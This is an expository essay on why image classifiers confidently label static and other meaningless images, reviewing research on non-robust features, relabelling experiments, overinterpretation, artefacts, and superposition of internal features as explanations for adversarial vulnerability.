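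In one sense, the theorem about rays identifies the label, which is the one with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ in the last region. But $v_k$ is a product of all the network's layers, with one number for every pixel value, so finding the label this way amounts to repeating the full computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that networks trained on the same data all come to resemble the same linear classifier, which would explain why different networks often make the same mistake. In their test on perturbed digits, when a deep network and a linear classifier both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and an RBF network. If the same holds for images with no content, the choice of label depends on which patterns in the training photographs shaped the weights the networks share, and geometry alone isn't enough to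 identify those patterns.

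## Real cues that people do not use

If networks trained on the same photographs make the same mistakes because of patterns in those photographs, the patterns may be real clues to the label that people can't see or wouldn't use. Some clues of this kind are visible. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a classifier that seemed to detect cancer accurately but relied on rulers in the pictures, which were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. On this account, the static that networks label "lion" might contain something that accompanies lions in photographs.

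Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the best-known version of this account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ears or a tail over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well. Their main evidence concerns small perturbations of photographs, and further work is needed to extend it to images with no content.

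### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" broadly, for any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network represents it. Suppose there are two labels, with $y = +1$ for cats and $y = -1$ for dogs, and scale $f$ so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

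which means that $f$ tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the most damaging change that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those that change each pixel by at most 0.02. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

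Imagine that one camera took all the cat photographs and another took all the dogs. The cat camera makes the odd columns of pixels brighter by 0.01 and the even columns darker by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The dog camera does the reverse. Let $f$ be the average brightness of the odd columns minus that of the even columns, divided by 0.02. If the columns don't differ in any other way, $f$ is 1 for every cat and $-1$ for every dog, so it predicts the label perfectly. But if someone darkens the odd columns of a cat picture by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps, and brightens the even ones by the same amount, $f$ drops to $-1$ and the picture still looks like a cat.

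A feature can also be useful and brittle even if its brittle part contains no information. Suppose $f$ adds a reliable measure of cat ears to a measure of some irrelevant pattern that barely varies in photographs. The sum predicts "cat" well, but a perturbation that exaggerates the irrelevant pattern can reverse the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such cases, which Gabriel Goh had pointed out. Fooling a network therefore doesn't prove that the perturbation contains a real clue, so they needed an experiment to show that.

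### Training on wrong labels

The experiment had six steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, such as one of a frog, and choose a wrong label for it, such as "horse".
3. Adjust the pixels slightly so that the network labels the frog "horse".
4. Store the picture with the label "horse", though it still looks like a frog.
5. Do the same for the whole training set, then train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
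6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the change to each picture was at most 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly across the picture, that is about 0.009 per value, or just over two brightness steps. The researchers also used a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". In one version of the experiment, they chose each wrong label at random. In the other, they always used the next label on the list, so they labelled every frog "horse". The table shows how often the new networks labelled ordinary test photographs correctly.

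| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because the visible content of the training pictures is consistently misleading. A network that relied on it would learn that frogs are horses and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The new CIFAR-10 network got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned the correct labels from the perturbations. What the first network's gradient added to the frog pictures must therefore also help to identify real horses.

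The random labels gave higher accuracy, but this result is slightly weaker evidence because a perturbation can also push visible features a little towards the new label. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Goh found that this effect could account for only a small amount of accuracy. It can't explain the result in the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong label.

A control with a different source of perturbations supports their interpretation. The researchers made the next-label pictures with an adversarially trained network, which should depend less on brittle patterns. The new network trained on these pictures labelled only 5.8% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 65.5% of them the next label on the list, so it had learned from the visible content. When the perturbations came from the ordinary network, the new network gave the next label only 16.2% of the time.

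The patterns also help networks recognise objects in photographs outside the original test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of test photographs, the networks trained with random and next-label pictures scored 55% and 44%.

Shared patterns would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-label pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the ResNet-50.

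This account is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, and would explain why a network's weights favour one pattern over another.

### Adding perturbations to noise

Anyone can see the frog in that experiment, so none of its pictures is a fooling image. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki came closer to using fooling images in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), where they added perturbations to random noise.

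They first proved what should happen in a very simple case. The network has one hidden layer and two labels, and any two training images are nearly orthogonal, which means that multiplying them value by value and adding up the products gives almost zero. After long training, the network chooses between the labels by the sign of

$$\sum_n \lambda_n y_n \, (x_n \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the new image, the $x_n$ are the training images with labels $y_n = \pm 1$, and the $\lambda_n$ are positive numbers. The quickest way to raise this sum is to move $z$ in the direction

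$$\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$$

In this network, the direction is a blend made entirely of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. A blend of thousands of pictures can easily look like static to a person.

Kumano and colleagues then proved that a second network, trained only on noise with such perturbations, will almost always agree with the first if there are enough pixels and examples. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* contains a related proof that holds for any data distribution, but only for wide networks with two layers.

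Deeper networks trained on perturbed noise correctly labelled between 28% and 33% of real handwritten digits, and between 26% and 30% of the pictures in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. Guessing would get 10%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the networks scored about 10%, no better than guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues did better on CIFAR-10 by adjusting noise until its activations in the network's last hidden layer resembled those of a particular photograph, much as Feather and colleagues did to make late-stage metamers. A new network trained on the resulting static labelled 45.6% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they started from unrelated photographs instead of noise, the figure was 87.7%.

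Fooling images resemble both kinds of static in some ways. Like Kumano and colleagues' noise, they come from a search that rewards only the label. Static made to match a photograph has to reproduce a whole layer of activations, so it probably contains more information about real objects. But Kumano and colleagues also limited the size of their changes, which searches for fooling images usually don't do. Either the label-only search or the size limit could explain why their networks learned nothing about photographs.

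Their CIFAR-10 result also doesn't prove that the noise contained no clues. As they suggest, a network trained only on noise may not be able to apply what it has learned to photographs.

### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues removed pixels from real photographs by replacing them with a flat colour, starting with those whose removal reduced the network's confidence least. For CIFAR-10 photographs that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence, fewer than 5% of the pixels (about 50 of 1,024) were enough, on average, to keep its confidence at that level. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a label where people see nothing relevant.

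These images look a lot like the ones Gupta and colleagues made with SPOOF, which are also scattered dots on a plain background. But each dot in Carter and colleagues' images has the colour and position it had in a real photograph. This makes their study the closest evidence that images without recognisable content can contain real clues.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks and for people. "Selected" pixels are the 5% that remained after the removal procedure.

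| Who or what classified the images | Pixels shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on whole photographs | All | 95.2% |
| Network that guided the selection | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Another network trained on whole photographs | Selected 5% | 25.8% |
| New networks trained on selected pixels | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| New networks trained on random pixels | Random 5% | 51.3% |
| People | Selected 5% | 19.2% |

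Carter and colleagues conclude from the new networks' 95.0% score that the selected pixels form real statistical patterns, which hold for photographs outside the training set. This doesn't quite follow, because a trained network also guided the selection of pixels in the *test* photographs. The procedure favoured pixels that preserved that network's answer, so the selection itself could reveal the answer. If the procedure tends to leave a certain arrangement of dots whenever the original network classifies a photograph as a ship, a new network could learn that arrangement and score about as well as the original, whatever else the dots contain. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on untouched photographs.

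The random pixels also avoid it, and their accuracy of 51.3% is well above the 10% expected from guessing. About 50 pixels therefore contain a lot of information about the label, though much less than the 95.0% suggests.

Selecting pixels is also a kind of optimisation. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and the procedure looks for a selection that keeps the network's confidence high. The network may be confident about the result for the same reasons it is confident about optimised static, even though every pixel comes from a photograph.

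Four people classified 100 images each at this level of masking and scored 19.2%, compared with 94.8% for the network that had guided the selection. Networks that had neither guided it nor trained on such images scored between 25.8% and 29.2%, which isn't far above the human result. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of images, but most of the gap seems to be between one network and everyone else, including other networks.

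Some of the clues are easier to name in larger photographs. Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they showed mostly the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they showed sky. People can understand these clues, even if they would look at the object first.

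### Texture and local patches

Texture is another clue that people can see but may give less weight to. It is useful in ordinary photographs because, for example, leopard spots usually belong to a leopard. According to Carter and colleagues' summary of earlier research, Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2019 that convolutional networks rely more on local texture than on overall shape. Brendel and Bethge found that these networks, unlike people, could classify pictures that had been turned into textures.

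A network that mostly adds up evidence from small patches, and is little affected by their arrangement, would respond to the CPPN "remote control" much as AlexNet does. People can easily understand this explanation and use it, for example to predict that a new drawing of a grid of buttons would get the same label. The explanation works less well for static, which has no such parts.

Texture can't be the whole reason that networks and people differ, since training networks on images with altered textures did not make Feather and colleagues' metamers more recognisable to people.

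Newer designs may rely less on local patches, because a vision transformer can combine distant parts of a picture from its first layer. But Gupta and colleagues' results show no clear benefit for meaningless images. CPPN patterns fooled the transformer less than AlexNet but more than ResNet-50, an older convolutional design.

### Accidents of a single network

Some perturbations seem to contain no useful pattern. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on images perturbed like this did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist. They claim that useful non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable, which allows for other causes.

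Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. With ordinary perturbations, new networks scored 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for next labels. With Nakkiran's kind of perturbation, they scored 11.3% and 7.8%, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers then estimated how common the two kinds are. They trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. If a perturbation alters a pattern that matters in the data, the copies should change their answers too. If it exploits a quirk of the original network, they should hardly react. The measure is

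$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{d}$$

where $\tilde f$ is the copies' average output, $x_{src}$ is the original picture and $x_{adv}$ the perturbed one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number $d$ is its average value for two real photographs with the labels in question. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changed the copies' output as much as replacing a real frog with a real horse would. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

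The table shows the share of successful perturbations with low scores, for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

| Largest change to any pixel value (out of 255) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Score below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

Quirks of one network are common among the smallest perturbations but almost disappear among larger ones, where the search alters patterns that other copies of the network also respond to. Crawford and colleagues suggest that exploiting a quirk often takes a smaller change than exploiting a real pattern, but that the gradient tends towards real patterns when larger changes are allowed. They also note that quirks and real patterns probably lie on a continuum.

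Agreement between copies is weaker evidence of a real pattern than successful training is. The copies share an architecture and training procedure as well as the photographs, so they could all have the same quirk for reasons unrelated to horses.

Bugs are also much more fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes, of the kind the network had seen in training, to perturbed pictures. Ordinary perturbed pictures kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but pictures with Nakkiran's kind of perturbation kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually got their correct label back.

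### Finding out whether static contains a real clue

The relabelling experiment, Nakkiran's bugs and Crawford and colleagues' measurements all concern photographs with small changes, so their results may not carry over to fooling images. The transfer results for CPPN patterns suggest a mixture, in which real patterns could account for the label while quirks of one network produce much of the confidence.

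Salvatore and colleagues also got high scores from CLIP for a caption of random letters, which presumably describe nothing, so a high score alone does not indicate a real cue.

Static made by following the gradient can be checked simply against the definition of a useful feature. Subtracting the starting noise from the finished "robin" static gives a pattern $w$, which can be used to calculate $f(x) = w \cdot x$ for thousands of new photographs. If $f$ is reliably higher for robins than for other things, the static contains a pattern that predicts "robin" in the real world. A negative result would be harder to interpret because, for example, the network might respond to the pattern anywhere in the picture, while $w \cdot x$ detects it in only one place.

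Researchers could also show the static to fresh copies of the network, and shift or rotate it slightly, to see whether the label stays the same. Crawford and colleagues' score would need adjusting, because it compares two labelled photographs and the starting noise has no label. The most demanding test would be to train a new network on thousands of fooling images and then test it on real photographs. The CIFAR-10 result for perturbed noise suggests that the new network might fail this test, at least when the changes to the noise are small.

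### Artefacts and regularities

Even if the "robin" static passed these tests, it might not be a property of robins. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that a pattern that predicts the label may be an artefact, which comes from the process of observation rather than from the thing itself. A lens flare, for instance, indicates where the light is in a scene but is not part of the scene. Buckner thinks researchers have been too quick to divide everything into signal and noise, and adds artefacts as a third category.

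Buckner describes a stay in Germany during which cycling through one forest in bright sun reliably brought on a visual migraine, with a jagged, shimmering arc across the field of view. Nothing else brought one on during that time, so the arc predicted the forest perfectly, but Buckner's brain produced it in response to flickering light. An accuracy test on new photographs, like the one Ilyas and colleagues used, can't show whether a pattern is of this sort or is a property of horses.

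A pattern could also be real but undetectable by human senses. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and a bird may see striking markings in plumage that looks dull to people. Buckner therefore warns against dismissing a pattern as an artefact just because people can't recognise it.

Buckner connects the problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The green emeralds found so far support the claim that all emeralds are green, but they fit equally well with the claim that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue after it. People expect emeralds to stay green, but it is hard to say what justifies that expectation over the alternative. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that has served them well. That is a practical reason to trust it, but it doesn't rule out other categories that work just as well.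 A network lacks this evolved sense and may have found some of those categories.

To separate artefacts from real regularities, Buckner recommends working out how each kind of pattern arises, checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and intervening to see what changes. Treating the migraine would remove the arc but leave the forest unchanged, which shows that the arc was not part of the forest. For a classifier, a simple intervention could be to photograph the same robin with another camera. If the pattern disappears, it came from the first camera, like the stripes in the invented example.

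The answer also depends on the purpose, because bamboo is a good clue for sorting photographs by subject even though it is a poor guide to what makes an animal a panda.

### Whether an invisible clue can be understood

If the patterns are real and people can't perceive them, an explanation could be true and predict the network's behaviour without making anyone feel they understand it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that people can't expect explanations to be both faithful to the network and meaningful to humans as long as networks rely on non-robust features. Buckner is more willing to accept this, because explanations can have other merits, such as precision and factual accuracy, that may make up for being hard to grasp.

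People can understand things they can't see. The formal definition of a non-robust feature refers only to perturbations, not to people. The camera stripes are non-robust and nearly invisible, yet one sentence can describe them completely, and anyone with an image editor could add them to a picture. Similarly, biologists can use instruments to measure and study plumage colours they can't see.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that occur together with visible, robust features. Such a pattern looks meaningless on its own, as it does in a perturbation, but a person may be able to understand it through the visible feature it accompanies. Other non-robust features would have no such connection because they respond to artefacts of the dataset.

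This reply shows that an intelligible explanation is possible, but a real network's patterns may be much less simple than stripes. Kumano and colleagues' blend of training images has a short, clear description that explains why the perturbation works: add the pictures of one class and subtract the others. But to predict how the network would label a new piece of static, a person would still have to carry out that sum over every training image. A more useful account would have to break the blend into a manageable number of parts that each mean something, and whether that is possible depends on how the network stores what it has learned.

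## Interference between overlapping internal features

Many interpretability researchers think that networks store features in overlapping form. If so, an image could activate a feature without containing anything that the feature normally responds to. Elhage and colleagues set out this idea, called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and suggested that it might explain adversarial perturbations. Later studies have tested this on toy networks and altered photographs. Extending the explanation from perturbations to fooling images requires a further inference.

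### More features than dimensions

A layer with $d$ neurons outputs $d$ numbers. The simplest way to store features would be to give each neuron one. But a feature can also be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that appears more strongly when the feature is more active. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and activation $a_i$, the layer's output is

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

In a layer with $d$ neurons, at most $d$ directions can all be at right angles to each other, so if the layer stores more than $d$ features, some of them must overlap. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. In a layer with two neurons, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ don't overlap, but a third feature in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8.

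Larger layers have room for many more features. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04, so a 512-dimensional layer can hold far more than 512 features if small overlaps are acceptable.

Overlap is sometimes unavoidable. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that ResNet-18 calculates its 1,000 ImageNet logits from only 512 numbers, so the directions for the labels can't all be at right angles. AlexNet's last hidden layer has 4,096 numbers, enough for 1,000 labels, but it may also represent many other features.

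To read feature $j$ from the layer, later parts of the network can take the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference, the false activation that other features cause through their overlaps.

Interference does little harm on ordinary photographs because most features are inactive. Suppose five other features have an activation of 1, and each overlaps feature $j$ by 0.1 or $-0.1$. The interference is then at most 0.5, and usually less because some terms cancel. Gorton and Lewis explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that a network can also learn to subtract a fixed amount from each reading and replace negative results with zero. Subtracting 0.5 would remove all the interference in this example.

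### A hundred weak features in place of a strong one

A feature that responds to manes might normally have an activation of 1 when a photograph shows a lion. Suppose a picture with no mane activates 100 unrelated features at only 0.2 each, and each overlaps the mane feature by 0.1. Each then adds 0.02 to the mane feature's activation, for a total of 2.0, twice its normal strength. Subtracting 0.5 to suppress this interference would still leave 1.5.

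This is the same arithmetic as Goodfellow and colleagues' sum over thousands of pixels, but with features in place of pixels, and it also depends on the terms adding in the same direction. If half of the overlaps were negative, the total would typically be only about 0.2. A gradient search finds the helpful combination automatically because the gradient includes each pixel's effect through every overlap.

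If the 100 directions are at right angles to one another, the activations are identical to those that a mane at strength 2 would produce. Later layers receive only these activations, so they cannot distinguish this case from a real mane. Gorton and Lewis add that an attacker can repeat the process at every layer, with the false activations from one layer feeding into the next.

This would explain why perturbations look like noise, because the features a perturbation activates may have nothing in common except that they overlap the same target.

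Ilyas and colleagues attributed brittleness to the photographs, which contain useful patterns that a small change can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how its direction overlaps the directions that decide the label.

Applying this account to fooling images is an inference. Gorton and Lewis limited the perturbations in their toy models to 10% of the average size of an input, and Stevinson and colleagues' main tests on photographs changed each pixel value by at most two of the 255 brightness steps. A fooling image can differ from a real photograph by any amount, so a search can activate more features, and activate them more strongly. Static also has no correct label for the search to suppress.

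However, this freedom also lets the search activate the mane feature directly, by producing something that the network responds to as it would to a real mane. The CPPN "baseball", which has red stitching, may fool the network in this way. Interference is a more plausible explanation for static and for SPOOF's scattered dots, which contain nothing like a mane or stitching.

### A toy network with 100 features

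Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis began with the kind of toy model that Elhage and colleagues had used. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, each of which is a feature. The network compresses the list into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list, $x'$ is the reconstruction, and training reduces the squared difference between them. The columns of $W$ are the features' directions. Each learned feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of all the squared weights divided by 20 gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means there is superposition.

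Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features are active. When features are rarely active together, the network can represent more of them with little interference. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, with features present between 10% and 100% of the time, and searched for perturbations that made the reconstructions worse. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable. For another type of attack, which Elhage and colleagues had calculated directly from the weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

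Vulnerability dipped at one point, where the models stored features in pairs with opposite directions. Each feature then overlaps strongly with one other feature, so an attacker can't combine small contributions from dozens of features. This may explain the dip, though Gorton and Lewis leave the question open. Vulnerability seems to depend on the pattern of overlaps as well as the number of features.

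Making features rarer also changes the inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser models look less vulnerable, because fewer active features leave fewer outputs for an attack to change. They also tested the reverse direction by training new models on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs, without changing how often features were active. These models became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared closely, average overlap was twice as large in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one.

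Superposition therefore affects robustness in these toy models, and training for robustness affects superposition. But the toy models only reconstruct their input and have a single hidden layer, so they are much simpler than a network that recognises lions.

### Looking for overlap in ResNet-18

To study a real network, researchers must first estimate its features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a standard version:

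$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b), \qquad h' = W_{dec}\,z$$

The list $z$ is longer than $h$ and gives the activation of each learned feature. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the features' directions. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most of the values in $z$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

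Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 networks, one ordinary and three with increasingly strong adversarial training. When the autoencoders could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time, they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since greater overlap gives an autoencoder more features to find and makes them easier to confuse.

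In the same study, ordinary photographs activated an average of 126 features in the network's last stage. Perturbing photographs with a single gradient step raised the average only to 128, but many steps raised it to 351. The larger increase is what one would expect if strong attacks work by activating many features at once.

However, reconstruction error is a weak proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not think of anything besides reduced superposition that would lower it, but adversarial training might also do so by making a network discard fine detail. The activations would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped just as much. The jump to 351 is also ambiguous, because perturbed photographs produce unfamiliar activations, and an autoencoder may need more features to reconstruct them.

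Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. In ResNet-18, they tested only the reverse, changing robustness and measuring the effect on superposition.

### Calculating the attack from the overlaps

If interference makes attacks work, someone who knows how the features overlap should be able to predict the attack. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a toy classifier. Each number in its input is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The researchers can therefore check whether a perturbation has fooled the network or changed the correct answer.

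The classifier compresses its input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, using a matrix $W_e$, and then reads the logit for class $k$ along a direction $w_k$. Suppose an attacker wants to raise class $k$ over class $j$ as much as possible with a perturbation $\delta$ of fixed length. The best choice is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Each input value should change in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' directions. An attack that turns class 2 into class 6 will therefore usually change the evidence for the other classes too, in a pattern that looks arbitrary unless you know the overlaps.

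The perturbations that a gradient search found were close to this prediction. Cosine similarity is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random direction. Between the perturbations and the prediction, it was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. In a linear network, $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$ is the gradient of the gap between the two logits, so a search that follows the gradient should find it with or without superposition.

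Three other tests give better evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding classes without enlarging the layer made the network steadily less robust. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. In this toy setting, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and the vulnerability disappears when superposition is removed.

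### Why the same image might fool two networks

Two networks can have completely different weights but the same overlaps between features, because rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change the angles between them. Stevinson and colleagues proved that such networks have the same best attack.

They suggest that the training data can determine which features overlap, since a network does better if features that often occur together don't interfere with each other. To test this, they trained networks with 7 classes and 2 dimensions on three kinds of data, then tried attacks made for one network on others that had started from different random weights.

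| How evidence for different classes occurred together | Attacks that also fooled another network |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5% |
| In pairs | 33% |
| In a ring, with neighbouring classes often active together | 98% |

The independent data allowed many arrangements of the classes, and each network learned its own. The ring allowed essentially one arrangement, apart from rotation.

Something similar could partly explain why CPPN patterns transfer between networks. Two copies of AlexNet learned from the same photographs, so the same features occurred together for both, and their overlaps might be similar but not identical. The two networks would then often give an image the same label, but less often with the same extreme confidence, as Nguyen and colleagues found. But these experiments didn't measure AlexNet's overlaps, and shared patterns in the photographs could produce the same result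 without superposition.

### Attacks on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each successful attack, they calculated how much each label's direction overlapped with the difference between the target label's direction and the original label's. They compared these overlaps with the perturbation's estimated effect on each logit, leaving out the target and original labels because the attack is bound to change their logits.

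When an attack made the network classify a truck as a car, for example, it also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and estimated effects.

| Dimensions per label | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, 10 labels (CIFAR-10) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, 100 labels (CIFAR-100) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
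| Accuracy on photographs, 10 labels | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

The correlation rises as the layer gets narrower, as the account predicts. Some of this rise would probably happen even if the account were wrong. With 10 labels and 0.2 dimensions per label, the layer has only two dimensions, so few directions are available to an attack and any movement affects nearly all the logits.

The results in the right-hand column are harder to explain by superposition. Attacks still succeeded against the network with 10 dimensions and 10 labels, but the overlaps between labels predicted very little about the attacks' side effects. Either something other than superposition made that network vulnerable, or the important overlaps were between features in earlier layers, which the main experiments did not examine.

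Ordinary training choices can have the same effect as the narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without this layer, using different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. An attack will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and that weakness may differ between networks.

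### Robust networks with more features

Bereska and colleagues tested several types of network and found that adversarial training often increases superposition. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it.

They estimated how many features a layer uses from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activation, the effective number of features is

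$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four equally active features give an $F$ of 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activation and three others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with one calculated directly from the weights.

The effect of adversarial training on the number of features depended on how hard the task was for the size of the network. The number rose by up to 100% when a network had to distinguish only two classes, and fell by up to 60% when it had to distinguish ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. When the network was a quarter as wide, the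 number in the deepest layers no longer grew.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defence, while a network without it has to keep fewer features, with less overlap between them. This may reconcile their findings with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 was trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 labels, a much harder task than CIFAR-10 for a network of the same design.

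The results rule out the claim that robust networks always have less superposition, but interference could still be a cause of vulnerability, because the number of features doesn't measure harmful overlap. A network could store more features and still be more robust if the overlaps were smaller or involved features with little influence on the label. Gorton and Lewis's toy models also differed in robustness at the same level of superposition.

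This defence makes the account harder to test, though. If a robust network can have either more superposition or less, researchers can't confirm the account by measuring the total amount. They would have to measure the particular overlaps that lead the network to misclassify an image.

### Whether neurons can be understood one at a time

A more basic objection is that superposition may be less common than researchers thought. They adopted the idea partly because single neurons seemed to serve several unrelated functions. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread this evidence.

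Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, concentrates on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which learned from the same ImageNet photographs as AlexNet. In a well-known example, the network seemed to store a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata helped to find that example in 2019 but now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons.

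On this view, problems with the architecture and weak research tools made InceptionV1's later layers look incoherent. In a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things.

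Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Others have reached similar conclusions about language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the word "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

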